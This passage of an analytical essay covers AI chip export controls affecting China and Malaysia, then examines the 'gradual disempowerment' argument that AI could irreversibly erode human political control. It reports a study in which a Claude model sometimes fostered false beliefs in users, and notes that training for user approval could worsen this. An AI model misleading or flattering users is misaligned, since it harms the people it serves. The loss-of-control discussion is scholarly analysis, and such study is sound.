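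Even Americans have few ways to contest these decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, and licence applications are normally confidential.

### Nvidia and the H200

In late 2025 BIS still denied, by default, licences to sell China chips as powerful as the H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to change this, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had a close relationship with President Trump. Nvidia also fought the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said the company had spent US$5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it.

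Negotiators left the Gain AI Act out of the annual defence bill, as MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* (2025) reported. On 8 December 2025, a day after they published the bill, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200.

BIS moved to case-by-case review in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the main conditions. Sellers had to certify that there were enough chips for American customers, have the chips tested in the United States and check who would use them, including remotely. China could buy at most half as many as American customers did, and the US government would take up to 25 percent of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. The government therefore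 stood to earn money from sales it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

Nvidia and its Chinese customers were also able to comment on the proposed conditions for the sales, which the Commerce Department showed Nvidia early in 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese buyers for their edits, and its top lawyer, Tim Teter, passed on their position in a call with US agencies. This account comes from a congressional summary of Teter's testimony, described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, and it isn't clear that the department adopted any of the edits, but the future buyers of a sensitive technology could comment on draft safeguards that the American public had not seen.

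According to the same summary, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler let Teter contact officials who were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, had smuggled chips to China. The officials replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon had put on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. The 75,000 approved for Alibaba are less striking because, as Eastland and Ford explain in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, the Pentagon did not formally list that company until June 2026, after the approval. The public learned these figures only in November, when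 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to release them.

None of the chips had shipped by May. Beijing's own security concerns helped hold up deliveries, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Kessler later told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Reuters reported that in October a Chinese university with close military ties bought some H200s despite being on a US blacklist. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China.

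Nvidia clearly wanted this policy and worked to get it, which meets the intent and action parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. It is harder to show that the policy moved away from the public interest. The administration said the sales would strengthen national security, and several officials had argued publicly that the United States was safer if China depended on American chips. As with Greenspan and derivatives, officials' stated beliefs supported the policy that companies lobbied for.

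### Rented computing power

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. As China's imports of advanced chips fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

BIS acted against this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s, while a frontier developer uses tens of thousands of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future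 supplies.

The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H200s to serve local hospitals, then later wants to rent half the chips to a Chinese developer. It would need permission from the US government, even though it owns the chips and they would never leave Malaysia.

Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. BIS cites the risk that chips will end up in China. The exemption makes some sense because American courts can more easily punish American companies, but it gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft an advantage over local competitors, which may now wait months for chips.

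It is doubtful that Congress gave BIS this much power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. That bill has not become law. BIS now maintains that renting capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

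### The defence bill

Congress may soon decide some of these questions itself. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to agree to put three measures in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, and others of that class for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips.
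- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, either by location or by inventory checks.
- **The Match Act** would have the United States negotiate with allies over limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, then impose its own controls on their companies.

The final text was not yet public on 4 December, and both houses have to pass it. An earlier version of the Overwatch Act, which Mast (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have made BIS show Congress each proposed licence for China 30 days in advance. Congress could then have blocked the sale by joint resolution. But a president can veto such a resolution, and probably would if the administration wanted the sale. Congress reviews large arms sales in a similar way and has never blocked one by joint resolution. A ban written into law would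 therefore limit a president much more than a right to review each licence would.

Nvidia's influence has declined since it kept the Gain AI Act out of the previous defence bill. The Megaspeed investigation and the Democrats' election victory helped Nvidia's opponents. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House itself added the language on overseas data centres to the Overwatch Act.

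### Whether companies now rival states

In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued that the world had become "technopolar", with technology companies holding power that once belonged to governments. Chatham House, a London research institute, gives Ukraine as the clearest example, because Ukraine's armed forces came to depend on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites and nobody was sure who had the final say over their use.

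Nvidia's experience is strong evidence against the broad version of this claim. It is one of the world's most valuable companies, but it needed Washington's permission to sell the H200 chip in China, and then Beijing's reluctance held up deliveries. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although older and weaker chips still brought in US$2.4 billion there in the three months to October. It also plans to make some foreign cloud companies install software that can track their chips for US government audits, although it had previously joined other companies in objecting that such tracking was untested.

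Governments can also delay chip exports for political reasons. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips each to a Saudi company and an Emirati one. *U.S. approves Nvidia AI chip exports to Gulf* (Lim, 2025) cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had first insisted that the two countries make promised investments in the United States.

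A narrower version of the technopolar claim is more convincing. Nvidia helped to change US policy in 2025, which most countries could not have done. Its power came from persuading the government, and weakened when Congress turned against the company. Starlink's private owner, by contrast, could affect the service directly. Malaysia can regulate an Nvidia office in Kuala Lumpur but can't make Nvidia or the US government supply its data centres.

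### Malaysia's agreement with the United States

Malaysia assembles and packages many of the world's chips but does not make the most advanced AI chips or frontier models. In October 2025 it signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, which was threatening high tariffs on Malaysian exports. In the preamble, published by Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI), the two countries seek "increased alignment on national and regional economic security matters".

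Two clauses set out the terms of this alignment. According to the Malaysian blog charleshector (2025), Article 5.1 commits Malaysia to "adopt or maintain a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" when the United States imposes trade restrictions on a third country for security reasons. Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US".

Malaysians disagreed about how much their country had conceded. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said Article 5.1 required Malaysia to act only if necessary, in line with its own laws, and on concerns both countries shared. Azmin Ali, an opposition politician and former trade minister, called it the "most damaging clause" because it would force Malaysia to take Washington's side (The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*).

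Article 5.2 matters more for chips, and its effect depends largely on what "in force" means. OpenAI said its Pentagon contract referred to the rules as they stood when it signed. If Article 5.2 instead refers to whatever controls are in force at any given time, Malaysia agreed to follow rules that Washington had not yet written. The November 2026 rule shows how much such rules can change within about a year.

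That rule would affect Malaysian data centres even without the agreement, because the United States can cut off their chip supply. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", and the government promised to tell operators not to serve companies blacklisted by Washington. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had formally explained its requirements.

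On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips US companies make there go only to the United States. He refused to stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market. But he also said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

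The likely economic damage is smaller than this suggests. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated the curbs could cut growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case. The economy has recently been growing by about 5 percent a year. But data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so the government has good reason not to provoke the United States, which licenses their chips. Unlike Anwar, the officials who run BIS are not accountable to Malaysian voters.

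### American and Chinese offers

The United States and China both offer to help countries like Malaysia build up AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Under it, groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data centres, models and software for foreign buyers, and the US government helps with financing and diplomacy. The commercial logic, a former congressman explains in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), is that a country's choice of chips also influences whose software and services it uses.

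China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in the same week. It calls for shared infrastructure, open-source models, training for developing countries and a central role for the UN. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. On paper, these proposals go further than the American programme towards giving poorer countries a voice. Their actual influence would depend on the organisation's voting rules, which the plan did not set out.

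The American and Chinese offers also differ in whether the supplier can withdraw access. A country that downloads an open Chinese model can keep using it after a dispute with Beijing, whereas an American company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers. The German research institute GIGA (2025) notes that African countries already use DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, in education and agriculture.

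But an open model still needs chips, and China seems to have few to spare. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips within China in the first half of 2026, according to the Townhall article, while Nvidia and AMD sought permission to send China 3.4 million.

China is also willing to use exports as leverage. In October 2025 it announced licence rules for some foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. It then suspended the rules for a year in a truce with Washington. A country that switched from American to Chinese suppliers might still depend on a foreign government's export licences.

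### What the UN can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI in which every country has some say. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American opposition. Its job is to write an annual policy-relevant report on AI's risks and opportunities, without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other groups, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

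These bodies produce reports and summaries of discussions. They can't inspect a data centre, license a model or fine anyone, and the Assembly did not give them power to make binding rules. A second analysis by Chatham House concludes that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI, and that the UN's search for consensus may weaken any agreement it reaches.

The main obstacle is that the two leading AI powers don't want a binding agreement. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to restrict its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China won't let outsiders examine confidential models to check compliance. Many poorer countries care more about access to AI than about regulating it. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis.

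The scientific panel could still be useful before then, although even a good report would not change who decides where the chips go. Governments can't agree to limit a danger if they disagree about whether it exists, and many lack the experts to judge for themselves.

### The security case and the objection

The case for export controls starts with the military uses of AI. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that selling H200s would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. These chips can train a model to plan attacks or break into computer systems, and a seller has little control over them after delivery. Without a treaty, refusing to sell them is one of the few restrictions a government can enforce.

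Critics reply that controls help China's own chipmakers by giving them a protected market. The Townhall article compares chips to commercial satellites, which Congress put under the same export rules as weapons in 1998. Foreign manufacturers then began to advertise satellites without American parts. Huawei's shipments in China did rise, from just over 300,000 AI chips in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

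However, Beijing hesitated to let its companies buy the H200 even after Washington agreed, which suggests it would support Chinese chipmakers with or without American controls. Satellites are also an imperfect comparison, since European companies already knew how to build them, while Chinese chipmakers can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. Controls probably slow China down for some years but give it a stronger reason to catch up. Nobody knows how many years, and Mast's June text would have required the government to study the question.

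Even if export controls work, they bind countries that had no part in making them. One defence is that a seller may choose its customers. Malaysia has no right to Nvidia's chips, just as the Pentagon had no right to make Anthropic sell Claude on its terms. This defence works well for new chips but poorly for chips a Malaysian company already bought, because the United States is then regulating a business inside another country.

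Washington could meet some of this objection without weakening its controls. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, including from foreign companies and governments, though it doesn't have to follow them. Washington could also agree in advance which safeguards would qualify a country for easier access, so that Malaysia could choose whether to adopt them. Mast's June text would have taken a small step in this direction by lifting some licence requirements for trusted American companies and making BIS consider doing the same for certain allied countries. However, the list it used to define allies does not include Malaysia.

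## The argument that lost political control may not be recovered

Malaysia's leaders have little say over American export licences, but they depend on Malaysians for taxes, work and votes, so they have reasons to bargain on their behalf. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken such reasons in every country. According to the paper, governments respond to people partly because of votes and partly because they need people's work and taxes, and this need gives people some protection even where they can't vote. If AI removed it, elections might continue but matter less and less, and people might have no way to regain their influence.

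### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises:

1. States respond to people partly because they need their labour, taxes, military service and consent.
2. AI can replace much of what people provide.
3. Competition rewards the companies and states that make the replacement.
4. Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
5. People's means of reversing the process weaken as they come to need them.

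History supports the claim that states have depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make governments more inclusive. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. But history doesn't show how much influence people would keep if the state stopped needing them. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in democracies seek their support because they vote.

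Claims about how much human work AI can replace are mostly forecasts. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs, but AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60 percent for more than a century, so replacement on the scale they describe has not happened yet.

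Some of the competitive pressure is already visible. Companies adopt AI because they expect it to save money, and states race to develop it for military and economic advantage. The forecast is that this pressure will be strong enough to override the laws and customs that keep people in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues use redistribution to illustrate how losses could reinforce one another. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI profits to support everybody, people will have an income, but they will depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Influence has spread this way before, as when the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence both politics and culture. But it can also run the other way, as when harm in the economy leads to regulation. Any claim about which effect will dominate is again a forecast.

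The claim that lost control may not be recovered is the most speculative part of the argument, and the conclusion depends on it. Strikes and tax revolts work only against somebody who needs the work or the money. Protest works less well against a government that can use AI to predict and stop it. This could happen without a conspiracy or a hostile AI, with each company and agency doing what seems sensible at the time. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

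### The comparison with oil states

The closest existing comparison is with what political scientists call rentier states, whose governments rely on income from a resource such as oil instead of on their citizens' taxes. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups, and so needs public consent less.

Scholars disagree about whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies covered short periods and that their results could reflect other differences between countries, such as weak institutions, which might make a country both dependent on oil and slow to become democratic. They assembled data going back to 1800, used methods that allow for lasting differences between countries, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

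Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries producing at least US$100 of oil per person a year became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if the threshold for an oil producer is raised to US$500. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments nationalising their oil industries or renegotiating contracts in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the wider research, also found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

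Andersen and Ross's argument is stronger, because a long period in which most governments received little oil money can't show what happens when they receive a lot. They found that oil hindered democracy only once governments controlled the money. Private companies earn most of the profits from AI today, as foreign oil companies did from oil before the 1970s, so the comparison suggests little danger of this kind until governments depend on AI revenue.

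This complicates one proposed remedy. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) suggest taxing the use of AI models, as a percentage of the price charged for their output. They want legislators to pass the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a successful tax would also make the government depend more on AI for revenue. The danger is smaller than with a tax on AI companies' profits, because their tax would apply only to final consumption, so revenue would fall if people had no money to spend.

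The comparison with oil has other weaknesses. The evidence mainly concerns dictatorships that did not become democratic, rather than democracies that decayed. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered North Sea oil in 1969, and it remained one. On the other hand, oil revenue replaces only taxes, so an oil-rich ruler still needs people to run ministries and serve in the army. AI might replace some of those people too.

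Irwin and colleagues also go too far in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is a rich country whose citizens receive generous benefits but have never elected a national legislature. It is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little influence.

### Policy myopia

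A society might also fail to act because it never notices the loss. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible crises draw attention away from slow losses. Sahoo imagines a future in which very capable AI helps governments allocate money and attention. These systems favour sudden, emotional events, so officials keep moving staff and money to the latest crisis. Experts on long-term problems leave, and the government delegates more decisions to AI because fewer people can make them. Decades later, the AI is still applying the values people originally chose, and nobody has the expertise to change them.

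Sahoo models the capacity of people in government to question and change what AI recommends. In slightly simplified notation, the main equation is:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − δ*D*ₜ − α*U*ₜ)

Here *C* is human capacity in year *t*, and *D* is the share of decisions that people leave to AI. *U* is 1 if people's remaining skills go unused that year and 0 otherwise. The main simulation sets δ, the loss from delegation, at 0.08 and α, the loss from disuse, at 0.09. A government that delegates half its decisions and lets its remaining skills go unused therefore loses 13 percent of its capacity each year (0.08 × 0.5 + 0.09), and has about a quarter left after ten years. Sahoo estimates that recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years, though other values of δ and α give estimates from 8 to 50 years.

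These numbers are not useful as forecasts. The equation has no term for hiring or training people, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. Irreversibility is an assumption of the model, so finding it at every setting adds no evidence that it would happen in reality.

Sahoo also reports that American federal spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, fell by 39 percent after adjusting for inflation between 2007 and 2024, from US$150 billion to US$92 billion. This spending didn't recover when the economy did. This fits the idea that crises crowd out prevention, but the result depends heavily on which programmes count as prevention. One of the figures can't be right as described, because the paper puts prevention at about 86 percent of all federal spending in 2007, when the government spent more than US$2.7 trillion. Congress capped much federal spending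 in 2011, which may explain part of the fall. Sahoo acknowledges that the study covers only one country and that the model can't represent sudden political change.

The basic idea is plausible even without the numbers. A financial crisis put derivatives back on Congress's agenda, but if an agency loses a few experts every year, there may never be an event that makes the news.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

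The largest study of disempowerment in actual AI use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard for a scale with only four levels, because a model that rated every severe case as moderate would still pass.

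Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory. In 0.018 percent, the user showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 percent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those about software development.

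Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The risks became more common over that period, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, its users or who chose to leave ratings. Users rated the riskier conversations more highly than average, so a company that trained its models to please users might make the problem worse.

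None of this measures political power. A person Claude misleads about a partner's motives can still vote, and a well-informed citizen can live under a government that ignores the public. Sharma and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without individual disempowerment. They saw only separate conversations with one company's product and didn't know what users did politically. Even common errors might not affect an election if they pushed people in different directions.

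*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research finding that conversations with AI can change voters' preferences on contested issues. It also warns that people who let AI form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves. Both would be serious problems, but they concern how people vote, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that votes will lose their effect.

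### Strikes and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or freedoms often organise to get them back, and their resistance can change how a technology spreads. Countries with different institutions are also likely to take different paths, so a uniform worldwide decline is improbable. Jedlička adds that people who expect AI to displace them may force a change of direction before it becomes powerful enough to do so.

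This is a good objection to treating the decline as smooth or automatic, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They consider whether the economy, culture and the state could keep each other in check, and conclude that these systems can just as easily make each other worse.

Jedlička's historical examples are also mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanization. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, but they had leverage because the studios still needed writers. If AI could do the work as well, a strike would put much less pressure on an employer. Workers who want lasting protection should seek it while employers still need them, preferably in law, because contracts expire. Jedlička accepts that societies may not correct themselves as they have in the past, and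 that people could permanently lose control of AI.

### Voters and courts

Voters and judges can respond without a strike. In a chapter summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yardımcı describes AI's risks to democracy as serious but avoidable with regulation, human oversight and better public understanding of AI. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses court challenges to AI decisions to argue that the rights to due process and equal protection can make such decisions more accountable. Recent events support both views, since a court case helped end Robodebt and American voters rejected data centres in most local ballots in November 2026.

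*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to restrain large technology companies and AI. It argues that democracy has always been compatible with great inequalities of wealth and influence. This goes too far, because democracies have imposed costly rules on rich industries such as tobacco and banking. But those rules often came decades after the harm began, and a similar delay with AI would be worrying because political displacement may become harder to reverse with time.

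Voters and courts also had these successes while governments still needed people's work and taxes, so they can't show what would happen if that changed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes law as a key way to preserve human participation when competition favours replacing people. A law can do this by binding every competitor, so nobody loses business by obeying it. But a national law doesn't bind foreign competitors, and no treaty binds them yet.

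Giving the government more power would not necessarily empower the public. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a government can use AI to strengthen its own control in ways that harm its people. A law that took decisions away from AI companies could leave citizens worse off if officials then used the same technology to silence critics.

### AI as a help to the public

AI could also make public control easier. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that AI agents with information about their users' preferences could take part in public consultations on their behalf, or just alert them to proposed laws that matter to them. A tenant who would never read a housing bill might then learn about it in time to object. Large companies already pay people to follow legislation, so cheap AI would probably help ordinary citizens more. Regulators short of specialists could use AI to check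 documents they now take on trust.

Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI delegates to speak for people, so they don't regard all political uses of AI as harmful. But it is difficult to tell whether AI is helping people take part in politics or replacing them. If millions of agents send comments to a ministry, the ministry may need AI to read them, and the consultation could continue with hardly any people following it. To avoid this, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* recommends that AI offer several options instead of one answer, that people check what it writes, and that its use be optional. These measures would slow consultations, but people would still have to think about the question themselves.

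### What would count as evidence of irreversibility

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as humanity permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement. They also insist that each step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence.

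By this standard, nobody has shown that any society has irreversibly lost political control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, its role in policy and security, the complexity of laws and whether democratic methods still affect outcomes. These measures could show that people were losing influence, but not that the loss was permanent. The best evidence of permanence would come from attempts to reverse the loss.

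| What to watch | Evidence for irreversibility | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts to take decisions back | A legislature orders an agency to stop using an AI system, but the agency can't work without it | Agencies replace or switch off important systems at a bearable cost |
| Government revenue | Governments that live on AI revenue restrict voting or protest, and citizens can't stop them | Citizens of such countries keep their rights or win new ones |
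| Elections | Voters repeatedly choose new policies on AI, but nothing changes | New governments change the policies, and officials carry them out |
| Strikes | Strikes stop working in industries where AI can do the job | Workers in those industries still win lasting protections |
| Competition between countries | Countries that require human decisions fall behind and drop the requirement | They keep it and remain prosperous and secure |

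A few failed attempts to regain control would show only that doing so was difficult. In 2007, the American public's loss of control over derivatives might have looked permanent, but Congress restored the rules three years later. Failures of determined attempts in several countries with different political systems would be much stronger evidence of irreversibility. Successful attempts would not settle the question either, since a government that can switch off a minor system today might depend too heavily on a more important one in ten years to switch it off.

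Public agencies could start collecting better evidence now by having some staff handle a sample of cases without AI each year and comparing their speed and accuracy with the year before. If the results got steadily worse, an agency would know that its staff were losing the skills needed to take the work back, and it could train or hire others while there were still experts to teach them.
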